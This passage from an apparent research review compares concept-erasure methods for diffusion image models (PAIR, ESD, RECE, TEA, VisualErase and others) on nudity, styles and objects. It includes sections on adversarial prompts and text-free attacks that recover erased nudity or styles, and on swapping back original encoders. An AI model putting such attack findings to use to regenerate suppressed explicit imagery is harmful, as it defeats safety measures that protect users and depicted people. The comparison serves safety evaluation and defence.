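For Van Gogh's style, Kim and colleagues replaced SSIM with DINO similarity, because changing a picture's style alters its texture everywhere. They also used AugCLIP, which estimates the CLIP embedding of an ideal edit and scores each picture by its similarity to that estimate. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

| Method | ASR | FID | CLIP score | DINO similarity | AugCLIP |
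|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.67% | 17.56 | 26.48 | – | – |
| ESD | 0.67% | 19.24 | 25.63 | 74.28 | 70.60 |
| SPM | 7.00% | 17.51 | 26.45 | 87.25 | 81.80 |
| RECE | 2.33% | 17.27 | 26.49 | 82.89 | 77.30 |
| AGE | 0.00% | 18.81 | 25.98 | 76.60 | 71.70 |
| Co-Erasing | 1.00% | 20.26 | 24.87 | 68.99 | 67.00 |
| PAIR | 1.00% | 16.90 | 26.43 | 83.56 | 78.40 |

Here PAIR's consistency is well above that of AGE, ESD and Co-Erasing, and all four remove the style almost completely. RECE comes close to PAIR on every measure, though it is a closed-form edit that uses no images. If this test also has 300 pictures, the difference in ASR between PAIR and RECE is about four pictures. Someone who wants to remove one painter's style may reasonably decide that PAIR's gain over RECE isn't worth making 1,000 image pairs.

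### Objects

For objects, the safe image in each pair shows the scene with the object removed. The tests cover tench and churches, and the percentages are consistent with 500 images per object. Context-Aware Feature Derivation (CFD) uses a vision network to measure how much a filled-in region differs from its surroundings, and lower scores are better. Kim and colleagues averaged CFD over 100 images.

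| Method | Tench ASR | Tench FID | Tench CFD | Church ASR | Church FID | Church CFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.40% | 17.56 | – | 81.20% | 17.56 | – |
| ESD | 0.20% | 19.08 | 0.627 | 6.00% | 21.22 | 0.560 |
| SPM | 6.80% | 17.65 | 0.647 | 70.20% | 17.64 | 0.526 |
| RECE | – | – | – | 0.00% | 18.16 | 0.598 |
| AGE | 0.00% | 17.58 | 0.713 | 0.00% | 18.02 | 0.523 |
| Co-Erasing | 0.00% | 23.11 | 0.568 | – | – | – |
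| PAIR | 0.40% | 16.46 | 0.565 | 0.00% | 17.54 | 0.417 |

Text anchors were enough to remove both churches and tench. AGE left none in either test, while PAIR left two tench in 500 images. PAIR's clearest lead is in CFD for churches. For tench, its CFD is almost the same as Co-Erasing's, although Co-Erasing never trains on safe images.

CFD also favours replacing an object with background over replacing it with another object. Researchers designed it for editing tools that delete an object and fill the hole, and it penalises new objects in the filled region. PAIR trains on pictures edited this way. AGE redirects the tench to a related concept, so a man holding a tench might become a man holding some other fish. That could be a good result for the user and still get a poor CFD score. CFD also doesn't compare the new picture with the original, so it can't measure whether the man kept his face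 or pose.

### Fifty styles on UnlearnCanvas

UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark with 60 artistic styles and 20 kinds of object. Kim and colleagues used it to erase 50 styles, one at a time. In the table, "erased" is the share of pictures in which a classifier no longer recognises the target style. The other columns give accuracy for the styles and objects that the edit should preserve.

| Method | Style erased | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Harmonic mean |
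|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 99.0% | 90.3% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% | 90.5% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 90.4% |
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 79.7% |
| SPM | 60.9% | 92.4% | 84.3% | 76.7% |

PAIR erases styles about as well as ESD and damages neighbouring styles much less, which is good evidence that its Van Gogh results weren't due to luck. But the figures for the other methods come from the benchmark's original evaluation and don't include AGE, RECE or Co-Erasing. Concept ablation is the only method in the table that redirects a style to a named anchor, and it does so rather weakly here. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence on how image guidance compares with a well-chosen text anchor.

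### What the image embeddings add

Kim and colleagues also ran PAIR's two training phases separately on nudity, which allows a closer test of the image embeddings.

| Training | ASR | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 4.67% | 17.08 | 25.12 | 74.81 |
| Captions and images | 4.00% | 17.11 | 25.08 | 75.10 |
| Both phases | 2.67% | 16.93 | 25.10 | 75.11 |

Adding the image embeddings removes nudity from about two more images in 300 and raises SSIM by 0.29. PAIR's SSIM has a standard deviation of 0.12 across seeds, so the gain in consistency may be real, but few viewers would notice it. The difference in ASR could easily be due to chance.

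Running both phases removes nudity from four more images than the image phase alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that the phases complement each other. But if each phase on its own ran for only its share of the 1,000 steps, longer training could also explain the gain. A caption-only run of the full length would distinguish between the two explanations.

The caption-only run still uses the unsafe images for its starting latents and the pairs for the adapter's starting weights, so it isn't a text-only method. The experiment isolates the effect of the image embeddings, which is small once the rest of the method is in place.

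The unsafe images seem to help more as starting points for training, since starting from random noise instead raised ASR more than removing the embeddings did. Someone simplifying PAIR could probably drop IP-Adapter without losing much, but should keep the unsafe images.

### Does the matched anchor preserve the scene?

Kim and colleagues argue that the empty prompt discards structure that a matched safe anchor preserves. Their ablation tests this fairly directly by comparing ESD's objective with PAIR's under three ways of changing the weights: full fine-tuning, standard LoRA, and FiDoRA, the adapter that starts from weights chosen with the pairs. Each cell gives the result for ESD's objective first and PAIR's second.

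| Weights trained | ASR | FID | CLIP score | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.00% → 6.67% | 18.65 → 18.63 | 25.32 → 25.71 | 74.61 → 75.07 |
| LoRA | 12.00% → 4.33% | 20.89 → 19.06 | 25.08 → 24.74 | 74.78 → 73.50 |
| FiDoRA | 6.33% → 2.67% | 18.63 → 16.93 | 25.44 → 25.10 | 75.01 → 75.11 |

PAIR's objective reduces ASR by about 4 images in 300 with full fine-tuning, 23 with LoRA and 11 with FiDoRA. It also improves FID with both adapters. But SSIM rises by 0.46 with full fine-tuning, falls by 1.28 with LoRA and rises by 0.10 with FiDoRA. The FiDoRA change is smaller than PAIR's standard deviation between seeds, and the full fine-tuning change is only slightly larger than ESD's, which is 0.38.

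In these results, the matched anchor makes erasure more effective but has no consistent effect on how much of the scene survives. With FiDoRA, ESD's objective and its null target preserve the scene about as well as the matched anchor does. The results therefore support a different claim from the one in the paper's title.

Clothing a nude figure lowers SSIM, so removing more nudity at the same SSIM still counts slightly in the anchor's favor. The effect on the average can't be large, though. With FiDoRA, PAIR's objective removed nudity from 11 more images, fewer than 4% of the total. Even if clothing each of those figures lowered its image's SSIM by 20 points, the average would drop by only about 0.7. Allowing for that, the matched anchor may improve consistency by between a few tenths of a point and one point.

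### What SSIM rewards

SSIM compares the edited model's images with the original model's, so an edit that changes nothing scores a perfect 100. This explains why SPM, with an ASR of 25%, has the highest SSIM in the nudity test, 80.69. Kim and colleagues call that score uninformative and compare consistency only among methods with an ASR below 10%. This rule is sensible, but SSIM still favors weaker erasure below the cutoff. PAIR's SSIM rose when its training pairs were deliberately corrupted, because the model then erased less.

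About half of the original pictures contain no nudity, so a perfect method would leave those alone and change only the rest. If the average covers all the prompts, it can't show whether a method changed the right pictures. Suppose one method leaves the harmless half untouched, scoring 100, and redraws the nude half so heavily that it scores 50. A second method alters every picture moderately and scores 75 on each. Both average 75, even though only the second changed any harmless pictures.

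Kim and colleagues checked SSIM against LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look, and found a correlation of −0.98. The SSIM results are therefore unlikely to be an artifact of its formula, but an unchanged picture gets the best score on both metrics.

SSIM values, like FID values, are hard to compare across papers. Hong and colleagues reported 0.231 for ESD after it removed nudity, while the figure here is 0.746. The prompts differ, and the version of ESD probably does too. Either difference could change the result.

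A more useful test would separate pictures that needed a change from those that didn't. For harmless originals, SSIM is already a suitable measure. For nude ones, researchers could mask the body and compare only the rest of the picture, such as the face, furniture and background. They would count pictures that are still nude as failures, however closely they match the original.

### The harmonic mean

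Kim and colleagues combine their scores into one number with the harmonic mean:

$$H=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the scores for one method. For metrics where lower is better, such as ASR and FID, the score is 100 minus the value. A single low score reduces the harmonic mean more than it reduces an ordinary average, which suits a task where good removal can't make up for ruined pictures. PAIR has the highest value for nudity at 66.83, followed by RECE at 64.66, AGE at 64.02, Co-Erasing at 60.03, ESD at 56.04 and SPM at 51.60.

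The formula works best when every score can approach 100, but even the original model's CLIP score is only 26.48. For PAIR, the CLIP score contributes a third of the sum in the denominator. Near PAIR's values, one extra CLIP point raises the mean as much as nine points of SSIM or fifteen points of ASR. This weighting is hard to justify, and it happens to work against PAIR, which has the lowest CLIP score.

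The choice of columns favours PAIR, because five of the eight scores measure removal and three of those use adversarial prompts. With only the ImageGuard ASR, FID, CLIP score and SSIM, the same formula gives 53.2 for RECE, 53.0 for PAIR, 52.7 for SPM and 52.6 for ESD. Adding the NudeNet ASR brings RECE and PAIR level at 58.4. PAIR's overall lead therefore comes almost entirely from its results on adversarial prompts. On ordinary prompts, its score under the formula is about the same as that of a method that leaves nudity in a quarter of the pictures.

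The harmonic mean is easier to defend for UnlearnCanvas because it combines three accuracies that can all reach 100%, and only one of them measures removal. For the other tests, the separate columns are more useful.

### Human and model judges

Fifty volunteers judged the nudity erasure results in 50 randomly chosen cases. For each case, they saw the original picture and the versions produced by PAIR, ESD, RECE and AGE, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the best version. PAIR received 49.2% of the votes, about twice the 25% expected from guessing.

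Fleiss' kappa for agreement between the volunteers was 0.462, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the other three methods split the remaining votes equally, two volunteers picked the same picture about 64% of the time. The volunteers shared a general preference but often disagreed about individual cases.

Kim and colleagues also gave the 50 cases to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a multimodal language model from OpenAI. It chose PAIR in 37 cases (74%), ESD in 8, RECE in 3 and AGE in 2. It chose PAIR much more often than the volunteers did, so the volunteers' choices are the safer guide to what viewers would think.

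Both judges prioritized removal of nudity, then consistency with the original, then a natural look. A vote for PAIR could reflect any of the three. But ESD, RECE and AGE each left nudity in fewer than one picture in ten, so in most cases all four candidates were probably free of nudity and the choice depended on consistency and natural look.

These judgements are therefore better evidence of PAIR's visual quality than its SSIM is. PAIR's SSIM is only half a point higher than ESD's, yet GPT-5.2 chose PAIR's images more than four times as often. Viewers may care about a distorted face or an extra arm, which occupies few pixels and hardly affects the average. SSIM also doesn't measure how natural an image looks, which matters here.

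The studies can't show that the images are responsible, because they compare full PAIR with other complete methods. Neither study included the version of PAIR trained on captions alone or Co-Erasing, the only other method in the nudity table that uses images. Asking viewers to choose between caption-only PAIR and full PAIR would have tested most directly what they gain from image embeddings.

### Results from other research groups

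Other papers also compare text and image guidance, but each was written by researchers promoting their own method. Co-Erasing appears in several of these papers and does much better in the one that introduced it than in the others. Adding images to ESD cut ASR for nudity sharply in tests by Li and colleagues, only slightly in tests by Chen and colleagues, and not at all in tests by Kim and colleagues.

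Images of the unsafe concept evidently don't guarantee an advantage over text. On Kil and colleagues' safety scale, which also requires a picture to be relevant, Co-Erasing, which uses such images, averaged 34.5%, between two closed-form text methods, UCE (33.8%) and RECE (37.6%). SAFREE, which uses text alone and removes harmful directions from the prompt's embedding before generation, reached 54.5%.

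AGE also did worse outside its own paper. Bui and colleagues reported that it had the best FID of all the methods they compared for nudity, while Kim and colleagues found that it had the worst in their comparison. Using different captions could shift all the values but wouldn't normally reverse the order of the methods. Differences in settings or published weights are a more likely cause of the disagreement, and they might also explain some of AGE's low SSIM.

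The results for VisualErase, which also trains on matched pairs, suggest that ordinary prompts are too easy to reveal differences between the better methods. Xiang and colleagues measured how often the target concept appeared in images generated from such prompts, using their stricter evaluator for nudity.

| Method | Nudity found | CLIP score after erasing nudity | Van Gogh found | CLIP score after erasing Van Gogh |
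|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.6% | 26.6 | 76.0% | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2.5% | 25.6 | 2.0% | 25.9 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 26.4 | – | – |
| Concept ablation | – | – | 12.0% | 26.5 |
| MACE | 0.0% | 24.2 | 4.0% | 23.5 |
| RECE | 0.8% | 26.2 | 18.0% | 26.6 |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 26.6 | 0.0% | 26.5 |

UCE and MACE erase nudity as well as VisualErase does, without using unsafe-safe pairs. UCE, which needs no images, also keeps nearly all of the original CLIP score. For Van Gogh, VisualErase is the only method in the table that removes the style completely, although ESD leaves it in only one of 50 pictures. RECE leaves the style in 18% of pictures in this test but in only 2.33% in the PAIR comparison, so its near-tie with PAIR may not hold for other prompts. The table doesn't include PAIR, AGE or Co-Erasing.

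### Visual control and its cost

Dividing harmful content into finer categories, each with its own text anchor, can provide some of the benefit of example images. When Kil and colleagues merged their categories into a single concept, the average safety rate fell by 6.0 points. It fell by 8.6 points when they removed the example images instead. For sexual content, neither change made any difference.

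Images allow choices that are hard to express in words. A user can show that a fish should disappear without another taking its place, or that a celebrity's face should become an invented one. There is still limited evidence that training on image pairs better preserves the rest of a scene, but people preferred PAIR's pictures.

This control takes extra work. PAIR needs about 1.8 hours on one graphics card for each new concept. Xiang and colleagues report that VisualErase takes 14.2 minutes of training on a faster card to erase Van Gogh. Neither method slows down image generation afterwards, whereas example-based guidance does.

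PAIR's computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than its setup. To erase a new concept, the user needs prompts that reliably produce it, a classifier that recognises it and an editor that can remove it. Kim and colleagues used different classifiers for nudity, style and objects. There may be no classifier for a company's new mascot, in which case someone would have to check more than a thousand pictures by hand. With UCE, the user just types the mascot's name and an anchor.

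Kil and colleagues' example packs are a compromise, since the images are optional and a language model can draft the text. But the strength of the correction needs tuning for each concept. In their experiments with Stable Diffusion v1.4, it ranged from 7.5 for self-harm to 30 for harassment.

Training on pairs also requires creating and storing the material that the user wants to suppress. For nudity, that means about a thousand synthetic explicit images, which most organisations could handle with restricted access. Creating and storing sexual images of children would be a crime in many countries even if they were all synthetic, so text guidance is the practical choice for that concept, regardless of how the two methods score on consistency.

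## Adversarial prompts, newer models and several concepts

An edited model can pass every test on ordinary prompts and still generate the erased concept when someone deliberately tries other inputs to recover it. The methods may also work less well on newer models or when used to erase several concepts together.

### Why an erased concept can return

Redirection changes how a model responds to particular inputs. If an edit alters only the cross-attention layers, the word "nudity" sends a different signal into the U-Net, but the layers that turned the old signal into a naked body are still there. Any other input that produces a signal similar to the old one can bring the concept back, such as an odd combination of words, an embedding that corresponds to no word, or a half-finished picture that already contains the concept.

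Even within a single prompt, a concept spreads beyond the word that names it. A text encoder computes each word's vector from the context, so in "a nude woman in a forest" the vectors for "woman" and "forest" also carry information about nudity. Farashah and colleagues measured the effect with TEA, which retrains only the text encoder and uses safe prompts to mark a boundary. Adversarial prompts from the MMA-Diffusion (MMA) collection produced nudity 1.2% of the time when the training covered every word in the prompt, compared with 28.3% when it covered only the words that name the concept.

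### Blocking a concept or removing it

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two ways erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept but can still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. Redirecting a prompt to an anchor is avoidance by this definition, unless the training also weakens the model's underlying ability to draw the concept.

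They erased ten objects and three artists' styles, one at a time, with seven methods. Two of these are new here. Gradient ascent trains the model to do badly on pictures of the concept. Task Vector first trains the model to draw the concept more often, then shifts the weights in the opposite direction.

The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts. Textual Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk both search for inputs that make the edited model generate the erased concept again. In the completion test, the original model carries out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model carries out the remaining 45.

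| Method | Ordinary prompts | Textual Inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Completion | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
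| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts, but they differ on the other tests. UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD mostly block the concept, but after five steps by the original model, they finish the forbidden picture in a third or more of cases. Testing with one attack isn't enough. RECE, for example, resists UnlearnDiffAtk about as well as gradient ascent does but fails more than half the time under Textual Inversion.

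The methods that resist these tests also damage unrelated concepts the most. Some of the apparent removal may therefore be general damage, because a model that could hardly generate anything would also pass every test in the table.

The boundary between blocking and removal isn't sharp either. When the original model runs ten steps instead of five, STEREO's rate in the completion test rises from 3.2% to 21.2%. Task Vector resists both searches well, but its edited model can still recognisably fill in a hidden part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Lu and colleagues also added extra noise throughout generation, without an adversarial prompt. This occasionally recovered a church where both searches had failed, although they kept the best of several attempts, which makes recovery more likely.

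They suggest that what the model draws in place of the concept is another sign of removal. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tend to turn the concept into one particular neighbouring concept, while ESD produces a variety of pictures. This sign is of little use for anchor methods. If training maps Grumpy Cat to "cat", the replacement will be consistent whether or not the model could still draw Grumpy Cat.

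### Three sets of adversarial prompts

Kim and colleagues tested three methods outside the seven (AGE, Co-Erasing and PAIR) on nudity, using prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk (UD), MMA and Ring-A-Bell (RAB). The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each prompt set.

| Method | UD | MMA | RAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.53% | 88.00% | 100.00% |
| ESD | 12.63% | 30.10% | 67.37% |
| SPM | 41.05% | 70.50% | 40.00% |
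| RECE | 3.16% | 40.60% | 8.42% |
| AGE | 9.47% | 19.10% | 25.26% |
| Co-Erasing | 8.42% | 25.10% | 51.58% |
| PAIR | 7.37% | 7.50% | 20.00% |

No method performs best on all three. RECE has the lowest rates on UD and RAB without using any images, probably because it repeatedly looks for embeddings that still produce the concept and erases those too. But it fails more than five times as often as PAIR on MMA.

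The percentages are consistent with sets of 95 prompts each for UD and RAB and 1,000 for MMA. If those were the sizes, PAIR failed on seven UD prompts, Co-Erasing on eight and AGE on nine, so there is little difference between them on UD. The gap on MMA is much more reliable, with 75 failures for PAIR and 191 for AGE.

An attacker can choose whichever prompt set works best, so it makes sense to compare the methods by their worst results. These are 20.00% for PAIR, 25.26% for AGE, 40.60% for RECE and 51.58% for Co-Erasing. PAIR does best, but its lead over AGE is only about five prompts, and one in five RAB prompts still succeeds against it.

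Images of the unsafe concept seem to help somewhat. Co-Erasing adds them to ESD's objective and has a lower rate than ESD on all three sets, although the two were about equal on ordinary prompts. It is harder to tell what helped PAIR, because Kim and colleagues ran their ablations only on ordinary prompts. The image embeddings, the unsafe starting images or the adapter could explain PAIR's result on MMA.

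For styles and objects they used only UD, and counted an attack as successful if the concept was among the classifier's top three guesses.

| Method | Van Gogh | Tench | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.74% | 46.32% | 90.53% |
| ESD | 1.05% | 7.37% | 37.89% |
| RECE | 12.63% | – | 34.74% |
| AGE | 2.11% | 12.63% | 32.63% |
| Co-Erasing | 3.16% | 4.21% | – |
| PAIR | 4.21% | 3.16% | 31.10% |

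PAIR has a clear advantage over AGE only for tench. RECE, AGE and PAIR drew no recognisable churches for ordinary prompts, but failed on nearly a third or more of the adversarial ones. The lenient criterion may account for some of these failures, since a classifier could easily list "church" among its top three guesses for an image of a monastery.

These attacks weren't designed specifically against PAIR. PAIR trains the model to make a consistent shift from unsafe to safe, and an attacker who knew this could try to counteract the shift. Kim and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

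### TEA and attacks through text

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same attack on the same method. For MMA prompts against ESD, Kim and colleagues report 30.1% and Farashah and colleagues 45.6%. Xiang and colleagues report 13.1% with NudeNet and 0.7% with their stricter evaluator.

In the paper's own tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, TEA cut the success rate of MMA prompts from 93.2% to 1.2%, Ring-A-Bell prompts from 98.1% to zero, and P4D prompts from 86.4% to 2.2%. With ESD, the rates were between 26% and 46%. Two other methods that retrain the text encoder, AdvUnlearn and DES, averaged 1.4% and 1.2%, close to TEA's 1.1%. TEA trains in about five seconds, while AdvUnlearn, which trains against optimised attack prompts, takes about 15 hours.

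The wording of the safe prompts made little difference. Most of the original prompts described clothes, such as a summer dress or a robe. When Farashah and colleagues replaced them with prompts that only left out the word for nudity, the average success rate rose only to 2.5%.

But TEA can only block a concept, because it leaves the U-Net unchanged. Anyone with the weights could put the original text encoder back. Farashah and colleagues consider attackers who choose the model's inputs, including those who can see its weights, but not attackers who modify them. They also leave open whether a short round of retraining would restore the concept.

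### VisualErase and attacks without text

VisualErase trains the U-Net to turn unsafe pictures into safe edited versions, with and without a prompt. Xiang and colleagues tested it with six attacks that work through prompts or text embeddings, and with TINA+, which uses no text. For each method, the table gives the highest success rate among the six text attacks and then the rate for TINA+. The nudity results use the stricter evaluator.

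| Method | Van Gogh, text | Van Gogh, TINA+ | Nudity, text | Nudity, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.0% | 76.0% | 70.5% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 32.0% | 60.0% | 46.5% | 39.0% |
| MACE | 56.0% | 72.0% | 17.6% | 43.2% |
| RECE | 64.0% | 72.0% | 21.8% | 41.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 44.0% | 68.0% | 49.3% | 44.9% |
| STEREO | 4.0% | 46.0% | 1.1% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

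For nudity, TINA+ succeeds about as often against the five older methods as against the original model, so their edits evidently do little to reduce the model's ability to draw nudity without text. The gap between text attacks and TINA+ is largest when STEREO erases Taylor Swift. None of the six text attacks ever succeeds, but TINA+ succeeds 94% of the time. AdvUnlearn's results suggest that TEA would also be vulnerable, since both methods edit the text encoder.

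VisualErase's 0.1% rate for nudity comes from a single picture generated from the MMA prompts. Its highest rate for Taylor Swift is 8%. Xiang and colleagues looked at the eight pictures that a celebrity detector counted as successes for three of the text attacks, and judged that none resembled her.

These results are impressive, but they rely on an attack and an evaluator from the same group, and the nudity results are much further from perfect when measured with NudeNet. TINA+ needs a picture of the concept to start from, so it is more useful for detecting whether a model can still generate the concept than for obtaining forbidden pictures.

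The matched pairs can't explain this robustness on their own, because most of the protection against TINA+ came from training with an empty prompt. PAIR trains only with captions that name the target concept, so its pairs probably don't provide the same protection. Kim and colleagues didn't test PAIR against an attack that uses no text.

Protection against text-free attacks doesn't guarantee protection against text-based ones either. Changing only self-attention was enough to stop TINA+, but UnlearnDiffAtk still recovered Van Gogh's style in 3 of 50 cases. Changing both kinds of attention stopped both attacks.

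### Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Flux

Kim and colleagues also erased nudity from three newer models, using ordinary prompts for these tests. The table gives SSIM multiplied by 100. The FID values for FLUX.1-dev come from only 1,000 images, so they are much higher than the others and not comparable with them.

| Model | Method | ASR | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | none | 38.33% | 23.60 | – |
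| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | ESD | 9.00% | 32.48 | 75.97 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | Co-Erasing | 10.33% | 31.13 | 76.32 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | PAIR | 5.33% | 25.13 | 82.03 |
| SDXL | none | 30.00% | 17.07 | – |
| SDXL | ESD | 18.00% | 17.13 | 89.07 |
| SDXL | PAIR | 12.00% | 16.67 | 85.30 |
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 37.00% | 67.68 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | ESD | 9.33% | 67.44 | 77.01 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PAIR | 5.67% | 68.36 | 79.30 |

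PAIR removes more nudity than ESD from all three models. It performs best on v2.1, where it also preserves image quality and layout much better than the other two methods. These results are stronger evidence of PAIR's consistency than its half-point lead over ESD on v1.4.

PAIR is much less effective on SDXL, where it eliminates 60% of the nudity, compared with about 95% on v1.4. Roughly one SDXL picture in eight still contains nudity after erasure. ESD preserves the layout better on SDXL but eliminates only 40% of the nudity, so its higher SSIM is probably partly due to changing the pictures less.

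These tests didn't include AGE or RECE, so they can't show whether images still have an advantage over a text anchor on newer models. Kim and colleagues also didn't try adversarial prompts or other concepts on these models.

Farashah and colleagues tested newer models with adversarial prompts. Stable Diffusion v3.5 and Flux are flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise. TEA doesn't depend on that difference because it edits only the text encoders. On v3.5, it reduced the success rate of MMA prompts from 43.3% to 5.4%, Ring-A-Bell from 38.0% to 6.3% and P4D from 47.1% to 10.7%. DES, the next best method, had rates between 17.7% and 32.9%, but it did less damage to ordinary pictures, with an FID of 8.87 against 11.03 for TEA.

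FLUX.1-dev and v3.5 share two types of text encoder, so Farashah and colleagues loaded the edited encoders into FLUX.1-dev without further training.

| Prompts | Original, NudeNet | TEA, NudeNet | Original, LlavaGuard | TEA, LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90% | 12.20% | 11.50% | 0.30% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15% | 48.10% | 46.84% | 16.46% |
| P4D | 58.68% | 13.22% | 20.66% | 0.83% |

The transfer worked, but Ring-A-Bell prompts remained a problem. Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet had flagged pictures of clothed people because of bare shoulders or midriffs. They repeated the evaluation with LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to assess safety, and all the rates dropped. LlavaGuard may miss explicit pictures, since it flags only 11.5% of the original model's pictures for MMA prompts. Even so, it finds explicit content for about one in six Ring-A-Bell prompts after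 the edit.

Differential Vector Erasure shows that text anchors can also work on Flux without training. But its low failure rate for objects comes from tests with ordinary prompts, so it doesn't indicate how well the method would resist an attack.

### Erasing several concepts at once

A public image service would probably need to erase more than one concept. Kim and colleagues trained a single PAIR model on the pairs for both nudity and Van Gogh, and compared it with MACE, a method designed to erase many concepts together. The first row of the table gives the results of two separate PAIR models, one for each concept.

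| Method | Nudity ASR | Van Gogh ASR | FID | CLIP score | SSIM | DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, separate models | 2.67% | 1.00% | 16.93 and 16.90 | 25.10 and 26.43 | 75.11 | 83.56 |
| PAIR, joint model | 3.67% | 2.50% | 16.86 | 24.57 | 75.01 | 82.33 |
| MACE, joint model | 5.00% | 0.00% | 19.01 | 23.45 | 71.08 | 79.25 |

Joint training weakens PAIR's removal only slightly and has little effect on consistency. But it lowers the CLIP score below that of either separate model, so the pictures follow ordinary captions less closely. MACE removes the style completely, but it changes more of each picture and leaves nudity in slightly more of them, a difference of four in a test of 300 images.

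Farashah and colleagues tested TEA by erasing one, five and ten celebrities at a time. In every case, a detector recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of pictures. The recognition rate for 100 other celebrities was 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten, compared with 89.8% for the original model. GLoCE, which adds a separate module to the U-Net for each concept, had a slightly better overall balance at five and ten celebrities. But it left the erased people recognisable in 5.2% of pictures, and its modules make generation about 20% slower.

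A low recognition rate can be misleading, because a detector can't recognise anyone in a picture without a face. Only 66% to 74% of ESD's pictures meant to show erased celebrities had a detectable face, compared with at least 96.8% of TEA's, so nearly all of TEA's pictures still showed a person.

Attacks widened the differences between methods. With ten celebrities erased, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the target in 4% of cases for TEA, 38% for GLoCE, 76% for UCE and 92% for ESD. Each method was tested on only 50 images, but that is enough to separate TEA from the other three.

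The earlier tests of text anchors covered much longer lists of concepts. MACE worked for 100 celebrities, and UCE worked for 100 artists but not for 500. However, both AGE and UCE had problems when erasing 25 kinds of object together. Celebrities may be easier to erase because they depend on fewer cross-attention units than objects do, so the edits overlap less.

Kim and colleagues tried erasing at most two concepts at once with PAIR, and they leave larger-scale erasure to future work. Longer lists could create a problem that doesn't arise when text alone guides the erasure. Suppose a user wants to erase two actors who often appear together. A safe image that replaces the first actor may still show the second, so training on that pair would teach the model to preserve a face that other pairs teach it to remove. The user would have to check every safe image against the whole list.
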